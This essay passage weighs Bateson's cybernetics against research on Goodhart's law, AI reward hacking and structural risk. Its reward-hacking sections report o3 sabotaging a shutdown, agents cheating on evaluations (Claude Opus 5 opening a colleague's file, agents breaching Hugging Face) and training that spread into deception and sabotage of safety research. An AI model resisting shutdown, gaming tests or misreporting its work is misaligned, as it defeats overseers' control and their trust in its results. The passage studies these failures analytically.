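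Researchers have therefore also looked inside the models. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and his colleagues at Anthropic studied how one model named the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found a pattern of activity that stood for Texas, which the question did not mention. When they replaced this pattern with the one for California, the model answered Sacramento. This is evidence of a reasoning step that programmers never wrote, and it is hard to explain as repetition of a memorized sentence.

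Other evidence from the same year is less favorable. Keyon Vafa and his colleagues trained a model on simulated orbits until it predicted planets' movements accurately. When they adapted it to predict the forces involved, it did not recover Newton's law of gravity. Good predictions can therefore come from a patchwork of local rules. Both results fit the view that models understand some things in a useful sense and only imitate understanding of others, so tests are needed to tell them apart.

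Breakdown also remains a problem, though no longer an absolute barrier. Models can detect an ambiguous instruction and respond with a clarifying question, but Laban and his colleagues found that they often fail to recover from a wrong early assumption. A carpenter can feel that a hammer is loose, but a model may get no signal that its reply has failed unless a tool or a person reports it.

The argument from commitment does not depend on how engineers build a system. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ruled on a dispute involving an airline passenger who had relied on a chatbot's incorrect account of a discount. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, but the tribunal held the airline liable, much as Winograd and Flores would have recommended. The ruling establishes who is responsible for the chatbot's words but is little evidence about whether it understands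 them, since a six-year-old can understand a request to pick up the red block without being able to sign a contract.

The claim about living bodies would also apply to any language model. The essay *A More General Critique of AI* interprets Winograd's objections as applying to neural networks as well as hand-built programs, because he denied that cognition consists of grasping a world that exists independently of the observer. In 2024 Abeba Birhane and Marek McGann similarly argued that language is something people do together, with their bodies and with something at stake, so a model of text does not take part in it.

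Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, keeps only part of this position. He calls language models allopoietic, since they produce text for others and do not maintain themselves, but he also says they show remarkable intelligence and can converse about almost any subject like a well-informed expert. In his view, they lack needs. Animals must keep themselves alive, which gives them a basis for telling good from bad, whereas a model takes its goals from the user's prompt. He therefore disagrees with people who suspect that chatbots are conscious, and he counts the biologist Richard Dawkins among them.

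Heylighen's version is more plausible than the claim that only living things can understand. If cognition means acting to stay alive, a language model has none, but that is true by definition and is no evidence about what the model can do. If it means effective action in general, a model that repairs a broken program seems to have some. The connection between life and feeling is easier to defend, because pain and hunger help an animal stay alive, but it's an open question whether only a self-producing system could have feelings.

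Heylighen also concludes that models have no motive to deceive or dominate people, because they have no drive to preserve themselves. But an allopoietic machine can resist being switched off without such a drive, if staying on helps it finish a task. In 2025 Palisade Research, which studies risks from AI, gave OpenAI's o3 model a series of math problems and warned it that the computer would shut down partway through. In 7 of 100 runs the model sabotaged the shutdown, although the researchers had told it to allow this. The most likely explanation is that training had rewarded it for completing problems.

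## Goodhart's law and the single-variable argument

If o3 sabotaged its shutdown because training had rewarded it for completing problems, the reward was a poor proxy. A proxy is a measurable stand-in for what people want, and here they wanted a model that completes problems and also lets them switch it off. Bateson warned against maximizing single variables but did not work out when doing so causes harm. Economists and AI researchers have since answered much of that question through work on Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what it stood for once people use it as a target.

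### Four ways a measure can fail

In the early 1970s, the Bank of England hoped to control the money supply by setting interest rates. It relied on a relationship between money, incomes and interest rates that had looked steady but then broke down. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank, concluded in 1975 that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*).

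The American psychologist Donald Campbell stated a similar law at about the same time. He wrote that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more subject it is to corruption and the more it distorts the process it is supposed to monitor. Suppose a city pays schools according to their reading scores. Goodhart's law predicts that the scores will become less informative. Campbell's law also predicts that teaching will suffer, for instance if teachers drop history to drill for the test. Campbell's law is therefore closer to Bateson's argument, because Bateson cared more about damage to the system than about misleading numbers.

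Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms that can separate a measure from a goal. In regressional Goodhart, the measure equals the goal plus random error, so people chosen for high scores tend to have errors that raised their scores. If the goal and the error vary equally, an applicant who scores 4 points above average can be expected to be only 2 points above average in the quality being measured. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. The tallest player is probably not the best, though he is probably better than average. Every imperfect measure has this effect, but a statistician can allow for it.

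In extremal Goodhart, optimization pushes the measure beyond the range in which anyone has checked it. A wind gauge may read too low in winds above its design range, so its readings stop tracking damage when the damage is worst. Bateson's example of calcium, which is toxic in excess, also fits.

Causal Goodhart occurs when the regulator's own action breaks the relationship. An engineer may have a perfectly accurate model of where the wind blows hardest, but if she builds enough windmills there, they will slow the wind. This mechanism is the closest to Bateson's argument, because the plan changes the conditions it relies on.

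In adversarial Goodhart, somebody with different aims exploits the measure. British officials in India supposedly offered a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. That story may be a legend, but in 1902 French officials in Hanoi paid for rat tails and then found live rats without tails and people raising rats for the money.

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that whether a failed measure is merely useless or harmful depends on how often the gap between measure and goal is very large. Suppose a company hires people by a test. If the test's errors are all modest, the top scorer is still likely to be good at the job. But if a few applicants have seen the answers, they will take the top places, and raising the pass mark will mostly select them. The company then gains nothing from being more selective, and it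 loses if these applicants are worse than average.

### When an incomplete goal must do harm

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) asked when it is harmful to optimize a goal that leaves out some of what matters. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and gives a robot a proxy objective that counts only some of them. More of each attribute is better, but limited resources force trade-offs, and each attribute has a minimum value.

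Their first theorem is that if the robot's optimization settles on a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its floor. If an omitted attribute were above its floor, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise one that the proxy counts. The proxy would then increase, so the state would not be final.

Suppose a planner has 12 units to share among three goods, and their true value is the sum of their square roots, so each extra unit of a good adds less than the one before. The planner counts only the first two goods and gradually moves units to them from the third:

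| Units of each good | Value the planner counts | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 8 | 2.83 | 5.66 |
| 3, 3, 6 | 3.46 | 5.91 |
| 4, 4, 4 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| 5, 5, 2 | 4.47 | 5.89 |
| 6, 6, 0 | 4.90 | 4.90 |

The planner's first moves help people, and an equal split is best for them. But the value he counts is still rising when he reaches that split, so he continues until the third good is gone and people are worse off than when he started. If he had been able to move only a few units, pursuing the same incomplete goal would have left people better off.

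The loss in this case is limited, because the first two goods are still worth something when the third runs out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives the two conditions for unlimited loss. First, large enough changes to the world in any direction must be either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, for every level of utility, the set of feasible states that are at least that good must be closed and bounded.) Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough. For any level of utility, however low, there is then some floor for that attribute that allows the robot to push utility below that level, whatever optimization method it uses.

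How people value the goods determines whether these conditions hold. If true value is the sum of natural logarithms, the third good is like drinking water, which people cannot do without. An equal split is then worth 4.16, but when the third good is down to a millionth of a unit, the total is about −10 and still falling. If true value is the total number of units, every row of the table is worth 12 and ignoring the third good does no harm.

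Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also propose two repairs. One is to forbid the robot to change anything its proxy omits, so that any increase in the proxy is a real gain. This is safe but can miss opportunities. In the example, the planner would have to leave 8 units in the third good. He has already split the other 4 in the best way, so he would do nothing.

The other repair is to keep updating the proxy so that it counts the attributes that currently bring the most value for the resources they use. At the start, a little more of the first good is worth twice as much as the same amount of the third, so the planner is right to move units. When all three goods reach 4, a little more of any of them is worth the same, and he should stop. This works only if the robot does not waste resources or change the world faster than people can react, and if people can still change its goal. Without such limits,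 the best protection against the worst case is to switch the robot off immediately.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Goodhart's law usually concerns a measure that somebody tries to raise, but a forecast can also change what it predicts. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) studied such forecasts in *Performative Prediction*. They call a model performatively stable if it is the best predictor of the data that its use produces. Simon's self-confirming election forecast of 60 percent is a simple example.

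When the data change, developers usually retrain the model. In Simon's example, a pollster who kept publishing the last result as the next forecast would approach 60. Retraining does not always settle like this, and Perdomo and colleagues worked out when it does. Suppose drivers avoid a road when an app predicts traffic, so that the road's use, as a percentage of its capacity, is 90 minus 1.5 times the forecast. A forecast of 36 would be correct. But if the app starts at 40 and always publishes the last result, it will forecast 30, then 45, 22.5 and about 56. Its errors keep growing, like those of the engine governor that corrects too strongly.

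*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) warns against treating performative prediction as just another name for Goodhart's law. A forecast can change its outcome even when it predicts exactly what people care about rather than a proxy. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of predicting that a patient is likely to develop a condition so that doctors can prevent it. If they succeed, the prediction turns out wrong, and a hospital that judged the model only by its accuracy might discard it even though it helped prevent the condition.

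In *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) distinguish learning from steering. A video site can predict its viewers more accurately by learning their tastes, or by showing them similar videos until their tastes narrow. Steering viewers this way is a form of what von Foerster called trivialization.

### Reward hacking in 2025 and 2026

An AI system engages in reward hacking when it earns a high score without doing the work the score is meant to measure. A few years ago, deliberate manipulation of the score still seemed to be a future problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) did not expect this kind of manipulation, called adversarial Goodhart, in its experiments because the models were too weak. It discussed milder effects. For example, length often goes with quality, so a reward model can learn to favor long answers and encourage answers that are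 longer but no better.

By 2026, cheating by AI models was common enough to make some capability tests unreliable. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate the length of software task that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. The model sometimes exploited bugs in the tests or extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. Counting these attempts as failures gave an estimate of 11.3 hours, counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, and discarding them gave 71 hours, with an uncertainty range of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considers none of these figures robust. Because the estimate can change by a factor of more than 20, readers need to know how the evaluators classified cheating to interpret it.

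*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave nine AI agents difficult tasks and left clues to ways of cheating. The overall cheating rate, averaged over ten kinds of task, ranged from 11 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78 percent for Grok 4.7. In one case, Claude Opus 5 had to design a protein for an assessment of its abilities. After seven of its designs were rejected, it wrote that it should not look at a colleague's submission, then opened the file in its next step. Telling agents not to cheat often reduced cheating but did not reliably prevent it. A low rate shows only that an agent rarely took the opportunities the researchers had planted.

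Cheating doesn't seem to simply increase with capability. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which five models attempted to cheat in 7.8 to 14.1 percent of runs. The institute found no clear link between cheating and capability, and concluded that training methods matter a great deal. But Phan and colleagues found that earlier models cheated less on matched tasks, even when they found an opportunity.

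Reward hacking rates also vary widely among the newest models. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that the security company Gray Swan measured rates of 0.8 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. An earlier Astra model had a rate of 47 percent on CheatBench, but the tests are too different to show whether Astra improved.

The more capable an agent is, the more damage it can do by cheating. To raise its score, a weak agent can only copy an answer, but a strong one can attack the computers that hold it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Phan and colleagues note that investigators named reward gaming as a contributing factor.

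Reward hacking can also affect behavior outside the task. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes an experiment by the AI company Anthropic. Researchers gave a model hints about how to cheat on programming tasks and then trained it on such tasks. The model learned to cheat, and it also began deceiving people about its goals and sabotaging safety research. It did much less of this deception and sabotage when the training instructions presented cheating as permitted. The researchers changed what cheating meant in that setting but kept the faulty reward, so the reward alone cannot explain the other misbehavior.

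### Keeping two quantities within bounds

Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, tested something closer to Bateson's idea of homeostasis. They asked two small language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, to keep a quantity near a target while random changes pushed it up and down. At each of 100 steps, the model chose how much to add and saw its rewards and penalties. Both models mostly succeeded with one quantity. With two independent quantities, they often controlled both for a while and then kept raising one far beyond its target.

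In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both quantities close to their targets of 100 for 41 steps. It then began adding to the second one on nearly every step, and finished 227 units too high. In another run, it added more and more and finished nearly 11,000 units too high. On the second-to-last step of that run, it earned 325 points for what it added and lost almost 110,000 for the excess. It only needed to stop adding and wait, which the models could do when they had one quantity to control.

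The action that earned the most reward was also the one the researchers wanted, and the model could see every reward, so this is not an ordinary case of Goodhart's law. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models may have copied their own recent actions, or that training had taught them to treat more as better, but they did not test either explanation. They ran only ten trials per model and published selected examples without overall failure rates, so the experiment shows that such failures occur but not how often. Stronger models may not fail in this way.

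### Where Bateson disagrees

Bateson and the researchers who study Goodhart's law both trace a plan's harm mainly to what it leaves out. In both accounts, early success is misleading, as with the planner who reaches the equal split and the fisheries whose catches stayed high until the fish populations collapsed. Manheim and Garrabrant also hold that Goodhart effects matter more as optimization becomes more powerful, which is close to Bateson's view of technology.

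However, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's argument does not depend on feedback loops. In the 12-unit case, a planner moves a fixed stock of resources in one direction, and the damage would be the same if he lived elsewhere and never felt the results. Bateson was concerned with damage that travels through a circuit and often returns to the planner. Explaining some harms, such as antibiotic resistance, requires Bateson's account, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's is enough to explain the harm from a budget that deprives one department to fund two others.

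The deeper disagreement is about where the fault lies. In arguments from Goodhart's law, it lies in the choice of target or the strength of the optimization, so a better target or weaker optimization can fix the problem. Bateson thought it lay in the way people select what they notice in order to reach a goal. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second repair requires somebody to see that the third good is becoming scarce. Bateson would reply that the person who updates the proxy has the same purpose as the person who wrote it, and so is likely to overlook the same things.

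Most of the evidence from AI supports the first diagnosis. All nine agents in CheatBench pursued goals, yet their rates of cheating differed by a factor of seven. Cheating also fell sharply in a chess task when Phan and colleagues changed the target slightly, replacing a sentence about beating the best chess algorithms with one about showing chess ability against other players. If pursuing goals were the main fault, neither training nor wording should make this much difference.

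Developers also noticed the cheating, which Bateson's theory might lead us to expect them to miss. They had a strong reason to look, because cheating spoils their own measurements. METR raises a harder problem, which is that a future model with fewer visible faults could be more worrying, because it may have learned to hide them. The rate of detected cheating would then be a proxy that developers had optimized until it no longer measured honesty. Bateson's diagnosis is more useful here, because people who want to release a model have less reason to question a reassuring number.

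In BioBlue, the models neglected one of their tasks even though nothing was missing from the target. This seems to support Bateson more strongly, unless the models failed because they were copying their own recent actions. A model that repeats its last few actions is not selecting what it notices to serve a purpose, so its failures would be weak evidence about conscious purpose.

### Bounded goals and several goals

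A planner who stops when he has enough avoids much of the harm in the 12-unit case. People end up better off than they started if he stops before the value he counts reaches 4.71, and worse off only if he pursues the last 9 percent of the possible gain, so the limit does not have to be exact. *Embedded Agency* makes the general point that typical results avoid extremal Goodhart, while optimizing too hard leaves the typical range. A proxy can work well inside that range, as carbon dioxide does for the breathing reflex. Bateson's advice to keep variables within limits has the same advantage.

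Bounded goals do much less to prevent cheating. The protein task asked only for an acceptable design, and Claude Opus 5 still opened its colleague's file. If officials in Hanoi had paid each person for no more than 100 tails, people could still have raised 100 rats.

Adding goals helps if they cover something the old goal left out. Counting the third good would solve the 12-unit case completely. But Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems apply to any proxy that omits something people care about, however many things it counts. Pihlakas and Kuriakose recommend training models with diminishing returns on each goal, so that a model gains little by pursuing one goal at the expense of another. Their results show that stating several goals isn't enough. In a task with two goals that had diminishing returns, telling the models to balance them improved the results, but in some runs the models still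 ended up putting all their effort into one.

Wang and colleagues propose a way to keep an AI agent's goal within limits over a long task. A fast loop would repeat the original instructions and check whether the agent is drifting from them. If the agent kept drifting, a slow loop would revise the goal or ask a person. They offer this as a design principle, not an experimental result. It might prevent the kind of drift seen in BioBlue, but it would not protect anything that neither the instructions nor the person mentioned.

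Purpose still guides the choice of which variables to limit, but people with different purposes notice different things. A fisherman downstream of a dam will notice that the fish have gone, even if the dam's planners never counted them and he has no theory of the river as a whole. If he can demand a limit on how much water the dam holds back, the planners do not have to discover the problem themselves.

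## Structural risk: harm from systems of competing purposes

The fisherman downstream of the dam can get his limit only if the planners have a reason to listen to him. Planners usually work for a company or a government, which has its own purposes and often has rivals. Bateson wrote a few short passages on such organizations and the computers they consult. AI researchers have since worked out in more detail how competing organizations can cause harm that none of them intends. They call this structural risk.

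### Companies, computers and the rules of the game

In his 1968 position paper, Bateson described companies, political parties, unions and nations as "self-maximizing entities". The law treats them somewhat like persons, but he thought they were "aggregates of parts of persons". When a Mr. Smith enters his company's boardroom, his colleagues expect him to think only of the company's purposes, even if he swims in the river it pollutes. Bateson wrote that "mercifully" nobody can do this completely, so wider concerns still affect some decisions.

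Some organizations balance several concerns instead of maximizing one. The hospital board that Vickers described, for example, balances costs, staff and patients. But a company that strikes a generous balance may lose its customers to a less scrupulous rival. Bateson does not discuss this pressure in his paper.

Bateson came closer to the idea of structural risk in "From Versailles to Cybernetics", a lecture he gave at a college in Sacramento in 1966. He said that several governments were using computers to set foreign policy with game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Officials identified the apparent rules of international politics, added each country's weapons and grievances, and used the computer to find the move with the least risk of losing. Bateson warned that officials who follow its answer affirm the rules they fed in, and that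 if their rivals do the same, the rules become more and more rigid. He thought officials should ask how to change the rules, but he saw that they might prefer to follow the computer's answer because doing so makes them a little less responsible for the decision.

A small game shows what he meant. Two countries each decide whether to build a new weapon or hold back. Each cell lists country A's result first and country B's second.

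| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A builds | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Building is better for A whatever B does, since 4 beats 3 and 1 beats 0. The same is true for B. Both computers therefore recommend building, and each country gets 1 when it could have had 3.

Suppose that each round has an even chance of leading to another, for an average of two rounds. B will hold back until A builds, and then build in every later round. If A always holds back, it can expect 3 × 2 = 6. If A builds, it gets 4 in the first round and can expect 1 more from later rounds, for a total of 5. The computer's advice is now to hold back. Bateson was right that the advice depends on the rules officials supply, but game theory can also help officials compare different sets of rules. Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin had used this kind of strategic reasoning in 1961 to argue for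 arms control. Bateson also gave no example of a decision that a computer had made worse.

In his 1969 lecture "Pathologies of Epistemology", Bateson denied that a computer thinks. He said that "the man plus the computer plus the environment" thinks, because that whole system carries out the trial and error. This is a sensible way to look at a foreign ministry, where policy comes from officials who choose the rules, a machine that calculates, and rivals who respond. It would therefore be a mistake to trust or blame the computer alone. But Bateson's test for thinking was self-correction, and he conceded that a computer that controls its own temperature does some simple thinking. An AI agent that runs a program, reads the error message and fixes the code does much more thinking by that test.

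### Neither misuse nor accident

Most discussions once divided AI's dangers into misuse, in which somebody uses a system unethically, and accidents, in which a system behaves in ways its makers did not intend. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected that both categories focus on the last step before the harm. They proposed also looking at structure, meaning the incentives and surroundings that can push even competent, well-meaning people toward risky choices. After an avalanche, they wrote, it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what triggered the slide.

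In many such situations, changing one party's behavior makes almost no difference. Suppose ten companies each sell 100,000 cars a year without a certain safety feature. If one company adds the feature, raises its price and loses all its customers to the other nine, people will still buy a million unsafe cars. If its customers stay, the number falls to 900,000. The effect of one company's change depends on how its competitors and customers respond.

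AI can change the structure in which people act. Zwetsloot and Dafoe give the example of a country that fears a rival could use AI to track its missiles and submarines. The country might then strike early in a crisis, before it loses the ability to retaliate, even if no AI system takes part in the fighting.

The structure can also make AI more dangerous. In 2018, an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, the car had detected her early enough to stop, though commentators first blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared an oversensitive car would look bad beside competitors' cars. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit.

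The Uber crash was an accident with a structural cause, so the categories overlap. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* notes that the term will have vague boundaries if it means risks in which structural causes are especially important. The term can also sound like an excuse. In a discussion of *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI researcher Rohin Shah said "structural" suggests to him that no specific person or organization was in the wrong. Bateson invited the same complaint in 1969 when he said young people were wrong to blame the establishment because it was "part of the same error". But even if most people would have disconnected the brake under that pressure, that does not excuse the engineers who did.

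Changing the structure can make the safer choice the better one. If building carried a penalty of 2 in the game above, Country A would do better by holding back, whether the other country held back (3 against 2) or built (0 against −1). A regulator can impose such penalties on companies within a country, but Zwetsloot and Dafoe point out that no authority can do this between countries. They quote Bob Work, a former US deputy defense secretary, who thought the United States would adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so first and gained an advantage by "operating at machine speed". If officials in a rival country reason the same way, one false report that the other side has adopted such weapons could start both programs.

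Rival countries have sometimes agreed on limits anyway. Zwetsloot and Dafoe mention the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972, and the Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying gases. The protocol has lasted, but the United States withdrew from the missile treaty in 2002. Zwetsloot and Dafoe think such agreements require countries to agree on what the problem is and where to draw the line, and to have a way to monitor that line and the political means to punish violations. Monitoring is likely to be especially hard with AI, because satellite photographs, which can reveal a missile site, can't show how carefully a company has tested its software.

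### Institutions that need people

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes how people could lose control of their society without a sudden attack by machines. Machine learning makes it easier to achieve goals that people can measure over short periods. For example, it is easier to persuade Bob to vote for Alice than to help him work out whether she would create the kind of society he wants. Companies, police forces and legislatures already pursue proxies for what people care about, and Christiano expected AI to widen the gap between the two. People would notice the problems and patch them for a while, until the patching became too complicated for them. A country that slowed its use of AI would fall behind economically and militarily.

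Christiano was also worried about selection. Training keeps whatever performs well, and an AI system that seeks influence has a reason to perform well because doing so gains it influence. Such systems could come to dominate an economy, much as greedy birds can replace restrained ones. They might appear helpful until a war or a cyberattack made recovery impossible, and then stop cooperating. Christiano said he did not know how often training would produce them. He said both dangers might arise if researchers fail to build AI that tries to do what its operators intend.

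*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose influence even if every AI system did what its operator asked. According to the paper, economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems depend on human work. A ruler who ruins his population loses taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues think people underestimate the protection this dependence gives them because they have never lived without it.

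Suppose a government raises 100 units of revenue, 80 of them from taxes on workers. It could save 5 by closing schools and clinics, but workers would then produce less and pay 10 percent less tax. The government would lose 8 to save 5, so it keeps them open. If AI does most of the work and workers pay only 20 of the 100 units, the closures would cost the government 2 and still save 5. Once workers' taxes fall below 50, the government gains money by closing schools and clinics, even though nobody in it has become crueler.

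This government considers only its budget, but a real one might also lose the next election. Kulveit and colleagues cite rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue, as evidence of what happens when a government needs its citizens less. Research on these states is divided. The political scientist Michael Ross reported in 2001 that oil tends to make countries less democratic, but a 2011 study by Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, which covered much longer periods, found no such effect. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so responsive institutions can evidently outlast a government's need for its citizens' taxes. But an oil state still needs people as police officers and soldiers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken this protection too.

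They apply similar reasoning to culture. An ideology that destroys the communities that hold it usually disappears with them, which has limited how much harm it can do. If AI systems could sustain and spread an ideology, this limit might no longer apply.

Most of this is a forecast. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that labor's share of US output has stayed at around 60 percent for over a century. But economic figures might give little warning. In a simplified model they present, wages rise as automation begins and then collapse before machines can do every task, so a government that watched only wages would think things were going well until the collapse.

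*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces a path from widespread use of AI to lost jobs, and then to people who can't afford to live. People without wages also stop buying things, which should hurt the companies that replaced them and might slow further replacement through negative feedback. Kulveit and colleagues think this feedback could fail if AI systems came to control a growing share of resources, because companies could then prosper by supplying AI systems instead of people.

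### Would people stop it?

Institutions can keep each other in check, as when a government regulates companies, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that the same connections can also work against people. For decades, the tobacco industry used its money to influence governments and public attitudes. Repairing one institution can also put more strain on another. If a government supports people who have lost their jobs to AI, they depend on it for income even though it no longer relies on their taxes.

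Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects more broadly that such scenarios contain only positive feedback and show a society sliding into catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He thinks the outcome will also depend on how people interpret AI. He uses "social singularity" to mean a sudden break in society that people cause by anticipating extremely advanced AI, whether or not such AI arrives.

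The charge about positive feedback is overstated. Votes, strikes and an employer's need for workers are all negative feedback, and Kulveit and colleagues' main claim is that AI will weaken them. But Jedlička is right that anticipation matters. Workers who expect AI to replace them in ten years can strike now, while their employers still need them. *Gradual Disempowerment* could encourage such resistance, and its forecast might then prove wrong because people believed it and acted to prevent it.

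Resistance does not guarantee a good outcome. Jedlička expects serious conflict, and a frightened government might respond with more automated policing. Competition also limits what resistance can achieve. Drawing on Roland's *War and Technology* (2016), Jedlička argues that technology opens a door and people decide whether to walk through it. But if a country expects its rival to adopt a technology, it may think refusing to do the same is too dangerous.

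Governments sometimes look after people whose work they don't need. Democracies, for example, spend heavily on pensioners, partly because pensioners vote in large numbers. People who live on payments from an AI economy might protect themselves in the same way. The comparison is imperfect, because most workers expect to become pensioners and so have a reason of their own to defend pensions. Still, it suggests that voting can protect people who no longer work, as long as elections continue to determine who governs.

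Carl Shulman raised a more technical objection to Christiano. He thought that people with fairly well-behaved AI would immediately use it to build better AI and undo much of the damage, so a long, slow decline would be unstable. This is plausible for faults that everybody wants to fix, but less convincing when a powerful company profits from the fault, because that company will also have capable AI.

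If Heylighen is right that language models have no drive to dominate people, the main task may be, as he concludes, to make sure they apply human values intelligently. But his argument does not answer the structural one, in which the harmful purposes come from companies and governments.

### Bateson's premises and theirs

Bateson's argument overlaps with this newer work in some of its premises and departs from it in others:

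| Question | Bateson | Researchers on structural risk |
|---|---|---|
| Does harm require bad intentions? | No | No |
| How does it spread? | Through loops that the planner overlooks | Through reactions among rivals and institutions |
| Why do people make harmful choices? | Their purposes limit what they notice | Their incentives can reward the choice even if they notice the harm |
| What is the computer's role? | It is part of a larger system that thinks | It can replace people and may act on its own |
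| Where should change begin? | With people's ideas | Mostly with shared rules and institutions |

The reasons for harmful choices matter most. Bateson would consider much of the fault corrected if Mr. Smith saw all the effects of his company's pollution. But an official in country A can read all four cells of the game and still decide to build. Bateson understood rivalry, as his work on schismogenesis shows, but he had no model of how incentives can trap people who already see the whole situation. He also did not foresee machines that could take over the work of Mr. Smith, his employees and the police.

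Bateson's remark about Mr. Smith nevertheless anticipates part of *Gradual Disempowerment*. Bateson thought companies behaved better than their purposes required because the people in them could not think only about those purposes. Kulveit and colleagues make a similar argument about officials and soldiers who use their own judgment. An AI system might pursue a company's purpose more strictly than any person could. Heylighen gives some reason to doubt this, arguing that language models absorb human values from their training text. But a company that found those values inconvenient could try to remove them through further training, or buy a different model.

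Bateson's critique also applies to the people who try to reduce structural risk. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring what share of major company decisions AI systems make. If a government capped that share at 20 percent, companies could comply by having managers sign whatever the AI recommended. Officials who had promised to meet the limit would have little reason to check whether the managers read what they signed. People often fail to notice facts that it would hurt their interests to know, so incentives and blindness can reinforce each other.

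Both accounts call for changing the rules. In his 1966 lecture, Bateson compared this to changing the setting on a thermostat, which the weather cannot alter. He hoped that understanding cybernetics better would help people change the rules, whereas Zwetsloot and Dafoe emphasize monitoring and penalties. New ideas may have to come first, because somebody has to want a treaty. But in the game, even if both countries want one, each can still gain by building in secret if neither can check on the other.

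### Descent or resemblance?

These similarities do not show that AI researchers got their ideas from Bateson. Zwetsloot and Dafoe take the term "structure" from social science, and their article mentions neither Bateson nor von Foerster. Christiano's post doesn't mention them either, although he says that none of its concerns are new. Kulveit and colleagues cite the sociologist Charles Tilly for the idea that governments became responsive because they needed their citizens. Their account of culture draws on Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who study cultural evolution. They often write about feedback loops, but the term is now so common that its use is little evidence of what they have read.

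AI safety has clearer connections to other cyberneticians. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher whose work Kulveit and colleagues cite, has often quoted Wiener's 1960 warning that people had better be sure they give a machine the purpose they really want. Heylighen uses Ashby's work and the theory of autopoiesis to argue that fears of rogue AI are mistaken. Wang and colleagues cite von Foerster, but in discussing how to design AI agents.

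Kulveit and colleagues may also be connected to Bateson, more distantly, through system dynamics, a way of modeling feedback that the engineer Jay Forrester developed at MIT in the 1950s. Writers in that field use "shifting the burden" for a remedy that relieves a symptom while weakening a more lasting solution. Kulveit and colleagues use almost the same phrase for government support that leaves people dependent on the state. Forrester had worked on feedback control during the Second World War, so system dynamics and Bateson's later work both draw on the engineering of the 1940s.

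This evidence suggests that the AI researchers developed an argument similar to Bateson's, with some shared influences, rather than taking it from him. Richardson and Bateson also arrived separately at similar accounts of escalation in the 1930s. If the AI researchers reached their conclusions without reading Bateson, their agreement with him is slightly stronger evidence for the argument than if they had learned it from him.
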